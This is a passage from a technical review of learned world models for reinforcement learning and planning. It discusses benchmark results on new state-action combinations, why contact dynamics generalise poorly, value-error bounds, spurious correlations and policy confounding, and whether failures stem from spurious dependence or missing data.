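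- **Range:** at least 99% of the values lie between the lowest and highest values in the training data. The researchers skipped this test for angles, where the end points are arbitrary.
- **Distance from the average:** at least 95% of the values are no further from the training average than 99% of the training data are. The measure, known as the Mahalanobis distance, allows for how widely the data vary in each direction.
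- **Density:** at least 95% of the values lie where training data are reasonably common, meaning that the estimated density is above the lowest 1% found among the training data themselves.

All the variants passed. The researchers then applied a similar density test to the full combination of state and action, which is 7 numbers in Push-T and 33 in Insert-Peg. This measured how much of each variant the combinations in the training data already covered.

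These checks rule out unfamiliar positions and movements, but the physical event can still be new to the model. In Cube-Diagonal, the gripper's angle and the cube's orientation are both familiar from training, yet holding a cube by its edges is a new kind of contact. A model can fail there for the same reason that a driving model fails to show a crash when its training data contains none.

### What the image-based models did

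The researchers tested five world models that work from camera images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict an encoded version of the next image, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. The researchers trained all five only on the base tasks.

The researchers again used the cross-entropy planner, with 300 action sequences of 25 steps in each of 30 rounds. This time it carried out the whole winning sequence before planning again, for up to 50 steps in total. An attempt succeeded if it reached the state that a recorded demonstration had reached 25 steps after the starting point, within set tolerances. The success rates, in per cent, were:

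| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 |
| Antigoal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 |
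| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 |

In the variants with contact, success was lower than on the base task in 17 of 20 comparisons. It was lower in only 9 of 20 for the free-space variants, where Avoid-Peg, for example, was no harder than Insert-Peg for any model.

Sensorimotor World Model did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, although it uses the same kind of encoder and predictor as LeWorldModel. It is trained so that the action can be worked out from two successive encoded images, which means the encoding has to keep track of what the agent controls. This may explain its success, but it also receives only one past image, while LeWorldModel receives three. From three images, a model can infer which way the expert was moving and predict that it will continue, like the planners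 that relied on the car's own speed. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of images. Neither difference helped much with contact, since Sensorimotor World Model did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T.

### Giving the models the true state

A model that takes images as input may fail because it has learned the wrong effects of actions or because it misreads the scene. A new combination of familiar object positions can produce an image unlike any in training. To separate these possibilities, Nam and colleagues trained three more models that received the true positions and angles from the simulator.

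The table shows the range of the three models' squared prediction errors, measured over five steps of the simulation and divided by the same model's error on the base task. It also shows their average planning success:

| Variant | Error relative to base task | Success on base task | Success on variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free space* | | | |
| TR-Route | 0.01–1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid-T | 1.2–1.3 | 91% | 100% |
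| Avoid-Peg | 0.08–1.5 | 72% | 87% |
| Cube-Hop | 0.06–30 | 25% | 77% |
| *Contact* | | | |
| Stack-T | 70–476 | 91% | 64% |
| Antigoal | 13–52 | 91% | 79% |
| Extract-Peg | 3.6–54 | 72% | 20% |
| Cube-Diagonal | 0.6–1,026 | 25% | 16% |

With true states, all three models planned at least as well in every free-space variant as in the base task, and worse in every variant with contact. In 10 of the 12 comparisons with contact, the squared error was 13 to about 1,000 times as large. Because the errors are squared, a factor of 1,000 means the predictions were roughly 30 times as far off.

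These ratios also depend on how accurate a model was on the base task. Two of the models had errors about 1,000 times as large on Cube-Diagonal as on Cube, while the third had a smaller error on Cube-Diagonal. But the third model's error on Cube was already about 1,000 times as large as the others'. On Cube-Diagonal, all three had similar squared errors, between 0.03 and 0.05.

The true-state models learned from the same biased Push-T recordings as the image-based models, yet they predicted movement away from the block well enough to plan with near-perfect success on Avoid-T. The biased recordings alone therefore don't explain why LeWorldModel and DINO-WM failed. Some of the problem must come from how those models encode images or how the planner uses the encoding.

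### Why contact is harder

In free space, the next position is close to the sum of two effects, one from the current position and one from the action. A model that has learned both can predict the result of a position and action it hasn't seen together. Suppose recordings of an agent on a line show that action 1 takes it from 0 to 1, action 2 takes it from 0 to 2, and action 1 takes it from 5 to 6. If the effects add, action 2 must take the agent from 5 to 7. But if a block stands at 6.5, the agent hits it on the way, and the three recordings don't show what happens then.

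Contact also makes the effect of an action depend on several variables at once. The same push can slide a block, turn it or miss it, depending on where the agent pushes and how the block is lying. A model that has seen each push location and each block position in training can therefore still mispredict the result of a new combination.

Nam and colleagues argue that a model could still handle new combinations if each predicted variable depends on only a few inputs, the model has learned that dependence correctly, and those few inputs occurred together in training. In the room with two doors, for example, a model of door A would need recordings that combine door A's angles with the robot's actions, but not for every angle of door B. None of the eight models they tested limits its inputs in this way, so the benchmark has not yet measured how much a causal model would help.

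The variants may also be harder or easier than the base tasks. Nam and colleagues used AnyGoal only for testing, so there is no comparison with a model trained on recordings of each variant. Pulling out a peg and carrying it to a new place might be difficult for any of these models, even with suitable data. Planning probably improved in Cube-Hop partly because the robot no longer had to move the cube. The large rises in prediction error suggest that the models generalised badly to contact, but the success rates don't measure how badly.

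### Swapping the action

Nam and colleagues also looked for direct signs that a model ignores its action. They took states from the training data, replaced the recorded action with nine others, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. For a state s with recorded action a, the score is

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖,

where φ is the representation and a′ runs over the nine replacement actions. A low score means that the model responds little to the action.

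All the replacement actions were similar to ones in the data. In TwoRoom, they formed a simple grid of movements. Insert-Peg's actions are commands to five motors, so the researchers searched the recordings for commands that moved the hand to nine evenly spaced points.

LeWorldModel was given the test in all four base tasks and scored lower where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. In Push-T, for example, the model responded less to the action where the expert was usually heading for the block. One would expect this from a model that partly predicts the expert's habits instead of the effect of the action.

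In open space, an action moves the agent the same distance wherever it starts, so a correct model should respond equally everywhere. But the test measures changes in internal features, which need not be proportional to distance. Nam and colleagues note that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong prediction. The score also varies with the recorded action. In TwoRoom, even a perfect model whose features measured distance exactly would score 27% higher when the recorded action was a full step to one side than when the recorded action was to stand still.

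Comparing the predicted effect of each swap with the simulator's result would avoid these problems. Retraining the model on more varied recordings would then show whether the expert's habits caused the low scores. So far the result is a correlation, although a similar one appeared in all four tasks.

### When better predictions come with worse plans

In several cases, lower prediction error did not bring higher planning success. DriftWorld's error over five steps was about 99% lower on TR-Route than on TwoRoom, but its success rate was also lower, at 73% compared with 90%. Its error was 29% lower on Avoid-T than on Push-T, but it never succeeded on Avoid-T.

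Part of the reason is that DriftWorld's error is an average over the whole image. If the agent covers 200 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, a model that leaves the agent out can still get 99.6% of the pixels right, but a planner cannot use that model to steer the agent. For models that predict encoded images, Nam and colleagues suggest that the encoding may distort distances, so a state that looks close to the goal may be far from it.

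In TR-Route, only the agent's position changes, and all the positions are familiar. The images are therefore familiar too, so misreading the scene is unlikely to explain worse planning. However, planning became worse for only three of the five image-based models, and the other two succeeded every time on both tasks.

In Cube-Hop, two of the true-state models had squared errors 14 and 30 times as large as on Cube, but their success rates rose from 30% to 95% and from 21% to 58%. Many movements lead to the goal in free space, so a planner can succeed with a rough prediction. With contact, fewer action sequences work, and lower prediction error went with higher planning success more consistently.

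Even complete information about the state doesn't guarantee good plans. On the original Cube task, the true-state models succeeded in 25% of attempts on average, compared with 73% for Sensorimotor World Model, which had only images. The planner for the true-state models tried to match every number in the goal state, including the gripper's velocity and whether it was touching anything, although neither counted towards success. It could therefore reject a plan that put the gripper and the cube in the right place but left the gripper moving at the wrong speed.

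## How do wrong predictions turn into bad decisions?

In the robot experiments, some planners succeeded with rough predictions and others failed with better ones. A wrong prediction reduces reward only if it changes the agent's actions. Whether it does depends on which plans the planner compares and on its objective.

### Reckless with the wipers on, timid with them off

The world model trained on recordings in which the brake and the wipers agree 99% of the time has weights of −2.99 for the brake and −0.99 for the wipers. If the car is doing 20 m/s with the wipers on and nobody brakes, the model predicts a speed of 15.05 m/s after 5 seconds, but the car is still doing 20 m/s.

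Suppose a lorry is stopped 250 metres ahead, and the planner brakes only when it has to. The model predicts that the car will stop by itself after 20²/(2 × 0.99) = 202 metres, so a plan without any braking looks safe. If the planner follows that plan to the end, the car hits the lorry at 20 m/s.

On a dry road with the wipers off, the same model makes the planner too cautious. The model predicts that braking slows the car at only 2.99 m/s², so the planner allows 67 metres to stop when 50 are enough. It brakes too early and rejects gaps in traffic that it could safely use. If the planner also controls the wipers, it will switch them on in dry weather, because the model predicts that braking with the wipers on stops the car in 50 metres.

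The combinations the model gets wrong make up only 1% of the recordings. But if a planner tries the brake and the wipers independently, each half the time, it relies on the model's predictions for those combinations in half of its steps.

### How errors build up

The errors also build up over a rollout. With the wipers on and no braking, the error in the car's speed grows by 0.99 m/s every second. The error in its position grows faster, reaching 12 metres after 5 seconds and 50 metres after 10. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model that looks accurate one step ahead can still distort the estimated value of a policy over many steps.

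*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rollouts that accumulate small errors in this way from rollouts that leave the data altogether. Its method ends a rollout in either case. It estimates the model's uncertainty by training several networks on different samples of the data and comparing their predictions. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world practice and did much better than a conventional controller.

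Disagreement between networks is a good sign of missing data, but it may not reveal a spurious dependence that all the networks share. Suppose engineers fit the wiper model to several different samples of 10,000 recordings, with measurement noise of 1 m/s². The wiper weights would have a standard deviation of only about 0.05, but all of them would be wrong by about 0.99.

Frequent replanning can limit the damage. If the planner approaching the lorry replans at every moment, it always starts from the car's true speed of 20 m/s. It keeps putting off braking until about 50 metres remain, then brakes with the wipers on and stops just in time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, and suggests this was because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. But replanning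 can't undo a decision such as pulling out in front of another car.

### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

Choosing the plan with the best predicted result introduces a further error, even if the model is right on average. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the planner will overestimate the plan that looks best by 2.5, or by 3.2 if it compares 1,000 plans.

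The effect is strongest where the model's errors are largest, which is usually where data are scarce. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) describes how planners find actions that take advantage of errors in such regions, a problem called model exploitation. A spurious dependence makes this problem worse because its errors are systematic. The model predicts too low a speed for every plan with the wipers on and no braking, so a planner searching for a way to slow down without effort will reliably find a plan that doesn't slow the car.

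A planner can overestimate its plans without exploiting the model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the actual return. Every planner overestimated its plans by about 2, and the averages for the shortest plans ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. If searching the model harder caused the overestimates, a planner that also used the model's gradients should have overestimated more than one that only sampled plans at random, but the paper found no evidence of this. It attributes the overestimates to the value function, which the researchers had trained to lean towards good outcomes.

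### How much reward can a wrong model cost?

Zhu and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the environment:

|V_model − V_true| ≤ 2√2·R_max·√ε_π / (1 − γ)² + [R_max·γ·S_max / (2(1 − γ)²)] · [n_s·ε_c + (1 + γ_max)·λ_max·N]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R_max is the largest reward, S_max is the largest value of any state variable, and γ is the discount factor.
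- ε_π is the largest divergence, in any state, between the policy and the behaviour policy.
- n_s is the number of state variables, and ε_c is the largest error that remains when a model uses the right inputs.
- λ_max is the largest weight on a spurious input, and γ_max measures how strongly the spurious inputs follow the causal ones. (It isn't a discount factor.)
- N is the number of spurious inputs, added up over all the predicted variables. The paper writes it as the number of possible dependencies times the share that are spurious.

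A causal model has N = 0, so its bound is lower. This supports the idea that removing spurious inputs helps, but the bounds are too large to be informative. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100 R_max. With a policy divergence of 0.01, the first term alone is about 2,800 R_max. It would drop below 100 R_max only if the policy divergence were below about 0.0000125.

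The first term also stays the same when the model is perfect and the two values are equal. The second term is just as loose. A single spurious input with a weight of 0.22, as in one version of the wiper example, adds about 2,200 times R_max to the bound if γ_max is 0.99 and no state variable exceeds 1. Like the earlier bound on prediction error, this one suggests the direction of the effect but doesn't prove that a dense model harms any policy.

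According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), many bounds combine a term for the model's error with one for the policy's divergence from the data. These bounds go back to the simulation lemma. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) explain why they become useless at high discount factors. If a model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, the usual proof adds another 1% at every step, and the total soon exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the model still gets right, which retains at least 99% of its value at each step.

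For rewards between 0 and 1 that the model predicts correctly, their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

where δ is the share of misplaced probability. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1% can change a policy's value by up to 50 out of 100, and an error of 5% by up to 83. The old formula gives 99 and 495.

The new bound can't be tightened, because a simple example reaches it. In the example's environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the model falls short of the best policy in the environment by at most twice the bound.

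### What matters is the ranking

An agent only needs its model to rank policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in the environment. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable in problems with finitely many states and actions. Unless the model ranks all policies in exactly the order of their value in the environment, or gives them all the same value, it reverses the order of at least one pair. This holds even among policies close to the best one.

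Many such reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how accurate a model must be to rule out large ones. With rewards between 0 and 1, a reversal larger than ε is impossible if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

where δ is now the largest share of misplaced probability for any state and action. With γ = 0.9, values go up to 10, and ruling out reversals larger than 1 requires δ to be at most 1.2%. With γ = 0.99, values go up to 100, and ruling out reversals larger than 10 requires δ to be at most 0.11%. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about eleven times as accurate for the same relative guarantee.

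The wiper model's wrong predictions can leave the ranking of plans intact, depending on the goal. On a dry road, the model predicts that each second of braking lowers the speed by 2.99 m/s, when the true figure is 4. If the goal is to be as slow as possible after 5 seconds, the planner still correctly brakes the whole time. But if the goal is to slow from 20 to 8 m/s, it plans to brake for 4 seconds when 3 are enough, and the car ends up at 4 m/s.

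Some prediction errors don't affect the estimated values. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by adding the next reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same updates for the policies and value functions of interest. If an agent only has to open a door, a model that predicts the door correctly but the clock on the wall incorrectly is as good as a perfect model.

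*VPFlow* (2026) builds on this principle. Its world model only has to predict a state to which the value function assigns the same value as the true future state. This gives the model more freedom, but a mistake in the value function can then hide a mistake in the model.

### Heavy traffic by day, light traffic by night

An agent can also learn a spurious dependence without a world model. Ding and colleagues give the example of a car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic don't affect each other, but both depend on the time of day. A policy trained under these conditions may respond to brightness instead of traffic. It can then fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

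They describe such problems as a state-confounded Markov decision process. At each step t, the environment draws a hidden variable c_t, and every component i of the next state depends on it:

next sⁱ ~ Pⁱ(· | s_t, a_t, c_t).

The components become correlated because they share the hidden variable c_t. In the examples with the skipper and the door, the hidden variable influenced the recorded action, so an agent could remove the bias by choosing its own actions. Here c_t links parts of the state to each other, so a car that learns by driving still meets little traffic at night, whatever actions it chooses.

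The aim is then to find the policy with the best worst-case return when the distribution of c_t may change by up to σ. Ordinary robust reinforcement learning instead allows the outcome of each action to get worse separately. Ding and colleagues construct an example in which this distinction has a large effect. An agent chooses once and stays in the resulting state for the rest of T steps. If c = 0, action 0 leads to a state with a reward of 1 per step and action 1 leads to a state with no reward. If c = 1, the outcomes are swapped. During training, c is always 0.

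The ordinary robust agent always takes action 0, because its method doesn't account for the possibility that a change could make action 1 better. If σ is above ½, the best policy for a changing c is to take each action half the time. With T = 101 and σ = 0.9, this policy earns 51 points in the worst case, while always taking action 0 earns 11. According to the paper's theorem, the advantage is at least T/8 for any σ above ½, but in this example it is (T − 1)(σ − ½), which is less than T/8 when σ is close to ½.

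### Eight tasks before and after the shift

Ding and colleagues studied the problem in four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. They trained agents in a simulator with one pattern and tested them with a different one. Their baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy without a world model.

The paper's method, RSC-SAC, adds altered experiences to the training data of the same algorithm. It picks one component of a recorded state, such as a cube's colour, and replaces it with the value from another recorded state. It chooses the state with the largest difference in that component relative to the difference in the other components. A learned causal model then predicts the next state and reward for the altered state.

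The table shows the average rewards, scaled so that SAC scores 1.00 in every task before the shift:

| Task | In training | After the shift | SAC after | RSC-SAC before | RSC-SAC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Many cars by day, none in the evening | The reverse | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | The other car slows down to block | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
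| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only when the traffic light is green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | The reverse | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Lift | The cube is green on the left, red on the right | The reverse | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Stack | Cube and plate are on the same side | They are on opposite sides | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | The direction of the dirt matches the side a cube is on | The reverse | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
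| Door | The handle is low on a near door, high on a far one | The reverse | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

SAC kept 40% of its reward on average, and RSC-SAC scored 0.91 after the shift. Six other methods designed to make agents more robust did no better on average than plain SAC. Some of them trained on randomly disturbed states, but random disturbances don't produce a busy road at night.

The Lift task provides some of the clearest evidence that policies relied on a spurious correlation. A cube's colour has no effect on how to lift it, so a policy that ignored colour would have done as well after the shift as before. As in Lift, the shifts in Brightness, CarType and Wipe changed which irrelevant feature appeared with which relevant one.

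The other four tasks are harder to interpret. In Behavior and Crossing, other road users follow new rules, so even a policy that used only the right inputs would face something it hadn't learned. In Stack and Door, both of the rearranged features matter to the task, so the robot has to make movements it may never have practised, such as carrying a cube to the opposite side of the table.

RSC-SAC's advantage came from several parts of the method. In Behavior, its score after the shift fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without its rule for altering states, to 0.51 without the causal graph, and to 0.41 without the learned model. Penalising large input weights in SAC helped when the misleading feature was irrelevant to the task, but not when both features mattered. Altering between 20% and 70% of the data worked well, while altering 1% made almost no difference and altering more than 80% made the agent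 worse both before and after the shift.

When Ding and colleagues changed the cube's colour in Lift, the movements predicted by a dense world model, one without a causal graph, no longer matched the real distribution of positions. Predictions made with the causal graph still matched it. The paper does not measure this effect, but the result suggests that a dense model, like a policy, can learn to associate colour with position.

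The method has only been tested on states with up to 110 variables, not on camera images. Swapping components can also break real relationships, for example by combining one car's speed with another's position.

### Habits that create their own correlation

Policy confounding also occurs without a world model, but the agent's own habits create the correlation, whereas in the traffic example it comes from the environment. In one task from *Bad Habits*, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It earns 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one and loses 0.1 per step.

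At first the agent has to remember the signal. Once it always takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, it can work out the signal from its location, so it can forget what it saw without losing any reward. When ice is then added to the middle of the maze, the agent slips from one path to the other and continues to the wrong goal at the end of the new path.

The paper defines policy confounding by comparing two predictions. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent uses. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action, the expected reward satisfies

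R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same is true of the next Φ(s). The left side covers only states that the agent visits under its own policy. The right side covers every state with the same Φ(s), including those it never visits. On the green path, the left side always goes with a green signal, but the right side includes agents that saw a purple one.

The researchers compared two standard algorithms in this maze and two other small grid worlds. PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, first improved on the altered mazes and then got worse as its policy settled on a fixed route. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, continued to do well on both the original and altered mazes. But when the researchers reduced its memory in the first maze from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN also settled on a fixed route.

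More varied behaviour helped. With the small memory, DQN did well again when it took a random action 10% of the time. PPO's performance stopped declining in the first maze when random actions replaced 20% of its own. In a task where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door, random noise wasn't always enough. These environments are very simple, and the paper doesn't establish how common the problem is in realistic ones.

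*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes photocopies. It normally goes to the printer room only to make copies. When its usual route to the coffee machine is blocked, it passes through the printer room and returns with a photocopy.

Suau found that agents were less likely to form such habits if they learned from the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent can usually expect. The advantage contains the factor 1 − p, where p is how often that state and action occur among the situations the agent treats as the same. Rare experiences therefore count for more. One that accounts for 10% of those situations gets a factor of 0.9, while one that accounts for 90% gets 0.1. But PPO normally uses the advantage too, and it still formed habits in the earlier experiments. Suau reports that the result also depends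 on details such as how many experiences the agent learns from at once.

### Telling the model's fault from the policy's

A perfect world model would not have prevented these habits. The agents in the mazes and SAC in Ding's eight tasks learned in the true environment, and a perfect model would have given them the same experience. An agent that trains a policy on a world model's rollouts can therefore make bad decisions because the model is wrong, because the policy uses the wrong inputs, or for both reasons.

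One way to test whether prediction errors cause bad decisions is to replace the learned model with the true dynamics. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this with methods that, like MOPO, guard against uncertain predictions. These methods failed completely in most environments even though the model no longer made errors, so the cause must lie in how they train their policies. A low return from an offline agent is therefore not in itself evidence of a bad world model.

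Spurious correlations can also harm a policy directly, without a world model. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a robot learned to link a white background with pulling books sideways. It succeeded in 44% of attempts against that background, often pulling a book sideways and causing the one on top to fall. Identifying the misleading demonstrations and rebalancing the data raised its success rate to 84%.

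Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, compared agents with and without a world model on the same task. An agent moves a door with a lever, and a light indicates the door's position. The reward depends only on the door. In training the light follows the door, and in the tests it is either stuck at 0 or inverted:

| Agent | Light works | Light stuck | Light inverted |
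|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no world model | 18.61 | 17.64 | 9.61 |
| MBPO, dense world model | 18.64 | 16.96 | 1.30 |

A third agent, with a causal model, scored 19.06 with the working light and 19.05 with the stuck one.

SAC's losses must come from its policy. The pattern fits a policy that splits its response between the door and the light, much as the wiper model split the deceleration between two inputs. If the split is equal, a stuck light halves the response and an inverted light cancels it.

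MBPO lost about twice as much as SAC when the light was inverted. Caron and colleagues attribute this to MBPO's world model, which they say learned to predict rewards partly from the light and so reinforced the policy's mistake during practice. The test used only the finished policies, so the model could have worsened the result only during training. But the paper doesn't measure how much the model relied on the light. Its margins of error also reflect variation between test episodes, not between training runs, so some of the difference between 9.61 and 1.30 could be chance.

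A fuller experiment would train four agents, pairing either a dense or a causal model with a policy that either can or can't see the light. If hiding the light removed the drop in performance even with a dense model, the cause would be the policy's own dependence on the light. If the agent with the dense model still did worse, the cause would be the model's predictions.

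## Is the cause spurious dependence or missing data?

When the world model is at fault, it may be relying on the wrong inputs, or its training data may contain nothing like the situation it has to predict. Changing which inputs the model uses may fix the first problem, and recording more data may fix the second.

### The case for missing data

Hansen and Wang argue that world models fail mainly for lack of data. To test this, they assembled MMBench2, which contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including ones with robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games. The video covers 65,600 episodes with their actions and rewards, and every task has a simulator that can produce more. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten as unfamiliar environments.

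The model compresses each image into a code, predicts the next code from the action, and turns the result back into an image. Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of failure:

- Misread scenes: the model replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. In a new maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from training.
- Ignored actions: the predicted future looks plausible but hardly changes when the action does.
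- Implausible events: something physically impossible happens during a rollout, like the Pong ball that jumps back into play.

Hansen and Wang then looked for signals that could warn of these failures while the model is running. The first is how far a predicted code moves when it is turned into an image and compressed again. The second is how much a prediction changes as the model refines it step by step. The third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raised all three.

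On 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the model's rollouts. Quality here means the improvement over a trivial prediction that repeats the last frame. The researchers also tested how well the signals identified two kinds of failure. In the table, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | Model ignores the action | Rollout no better than a frozen image |
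|---|---|---|
| Change after compressing again | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during refinement | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement between random starts | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from the nearest data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals detect failures well, but scene motion may explain part of their success. When little moves, it is hard to predict more accurately than a frozen image does, and dividing by a small amount of motion makes the signals large. Motion alone identified poor rollouts about as well as the three signals did.

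The last two rows report more direct measures of missing data, and these predicted failures less accurately. The number of frames was barely better than guessing. Missing data could still be the cause, since a thousand nearly identical episodes leave the same gaps as one. But the signals' accuracy is evidence that failures are predictable, and only indirect evidence that missing data cause them.

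### Changing the data

A stronger test is to change the data and see whether the failures become rarer. The 20 longest tasks made up 26% of the training frames and the 20 shortest made up 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often. To measure how much the model used actions, they swapped actions between recordings and divided the resulting error by the error with the correct actions. They counted a ratio below 1.1 as ignoring the action.

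Resampling only for the part of the model that compresses images raised this ratio by 0.02, while resampling for both that part and the part that predicts the future raised it by 0.29. The recordings were the same in both cases, so the model had been making too little use of examples already in them.

For the ten unfamiliar tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 episodes per task in each of five ways. In the "curiosity" method, a planner searched for actions that would produce a high value of the first warning signal, and then carried them out. The researchers retrained the model on each set:

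| New data | Rollout compared with a frozen image | Swapped-action ratio | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 dB | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All five | +4.0 dB | 2.34 | 0.390 |

At −12.5 decibels, the squared error is about 18 times that of a frozen image, and at +3 decibels it is about half. Fifty episodes therefore greatly improved the predictions, but the task scores improved much less. Random actions score 0.118 on the task.

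Most of the improvement in prediction depended on learning to represent the new scenes. When the researchers retrained only the part of the model that predicts the future, using the random episodes, the rollouts stayed at −11.3 dB. This is a clear case of missing data, because the model had never seen these environments. It gives little evidence about whether spurious dependence causes failures in familiar ones.

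The task scores are also an imperfect measure of the world model. Random episodes improved the predictions but lowered the score from 0.276 to 0.228, possibly because the planner began its search from an imitation policy's suggestions. If the researchers also retrained that policy on the new episodes, the random ones would have taught it to act randomly and the expert ones to act well. Each score comes from only three attempts per task. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models or for real robots.

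### Why a model need not see every combination

Nam and colleagues argue that covering every combination of states and actions is neither realistic nor necessary. If each variable depends on only a few inputs, the data only have to cover the combinations of those inputs.

Suppose a machine has ten dials in a ring, each showing a digit from 0 to 9. Each dial's next digit depends on its current digit and that of the dial to its right. The machine has 10¹⁰ possible states, but the rule for each dial has only 100 possible inputs.

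A hundred recordings are enough to show all the inputs of all ten rules. The recordings can be numbered from 00 to 99, with the odd-numbered dials set to the first digit and the even-numbered dials to the second, so that in recording 37 the dials read 3, 7, 3, 7 and so on. Any two neighbouring dials then go through all 100 pairs of digits. A causal model that receives only the right two dials for each rule can therefore learn the whole machine, including the 9,999,999,900 states it has never seen.

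A dense model can't do this from the same recordings, because the odd-numbered dials always agree with each other, and so do the even-numbered ones. Dial 1 might depend on any one of the five odd-numbered dials, including itself, combined with any one of the five even-numbered dials. All 25 pairs fit the recordings perfectly, but only one is right.

Setting the dials at random would remove these coincidences. On average, it would take about 750 recordings to cover every combination of inputs for every rule. Those recordings would include only a tiny fraction of the ten billion possible states, so a model that treated each complete state as a separate case would learn almost nothing about the states it hadn't seen. A learner can benefit from the random settings only if it looks for rules with few inputs.

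Nam and colleagues' Proposition 1 states the general result. Let u_k be the inputs that affect variable k, and let r be the current regime, such as free motion or contact. Let ε_{k,r} be the model's largest error on variable k for values of u_k that occurred in training under regime r. For any new combination of state and action,

‖predicted next state − true next state‖ ≤ √(Σ ε_{k,r}²),

where the sum runs over the variables. With ten variables and an error of at most 0.01 on each, the total error is at most 0.032, however unusual the combination. The proposition makes four assumptions:

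- The state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and the environment works the same way in training and testing.
- Training identifies the correct rule for each variable on the inputs it covers, and the model can tell which regime applies.
- Each variable depends on only a few inputs, which the model also uses.
- In each regime, every rule meets only inputs that occurred in training.

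The proof is short. Each rule operates where its error is at most ε_{k,r}, and the squared errors of the separate variables add up.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption. The hundred dial recordings satisfy the conditions on the environment and on coverage, but they aren't enough for a dense model to learn which dials matter. Nam and colleagues present the result as one sufficient condition, and don't claim that expert recordings would reveal the correct rules.

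Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, had earlier calculated how much data this kind of structure saves when outcomes are partly random. For a model of complete states, their comparison uses a requirement that grows with |S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With k separate rules in each of m regimes, it grows with

m·k²·(|S|²|A|/m²)^(1/k).

Both expressions leave out a constant and a logarithmic factor. For the ten dials, which have one regime and no choice of action, the first is 10²⁰ and the second is 10⁴. Because neighbouring rules share dials, the second rises by a factor of 10, to 10⁵, which is still 10¹⁵ times smaller than the first.

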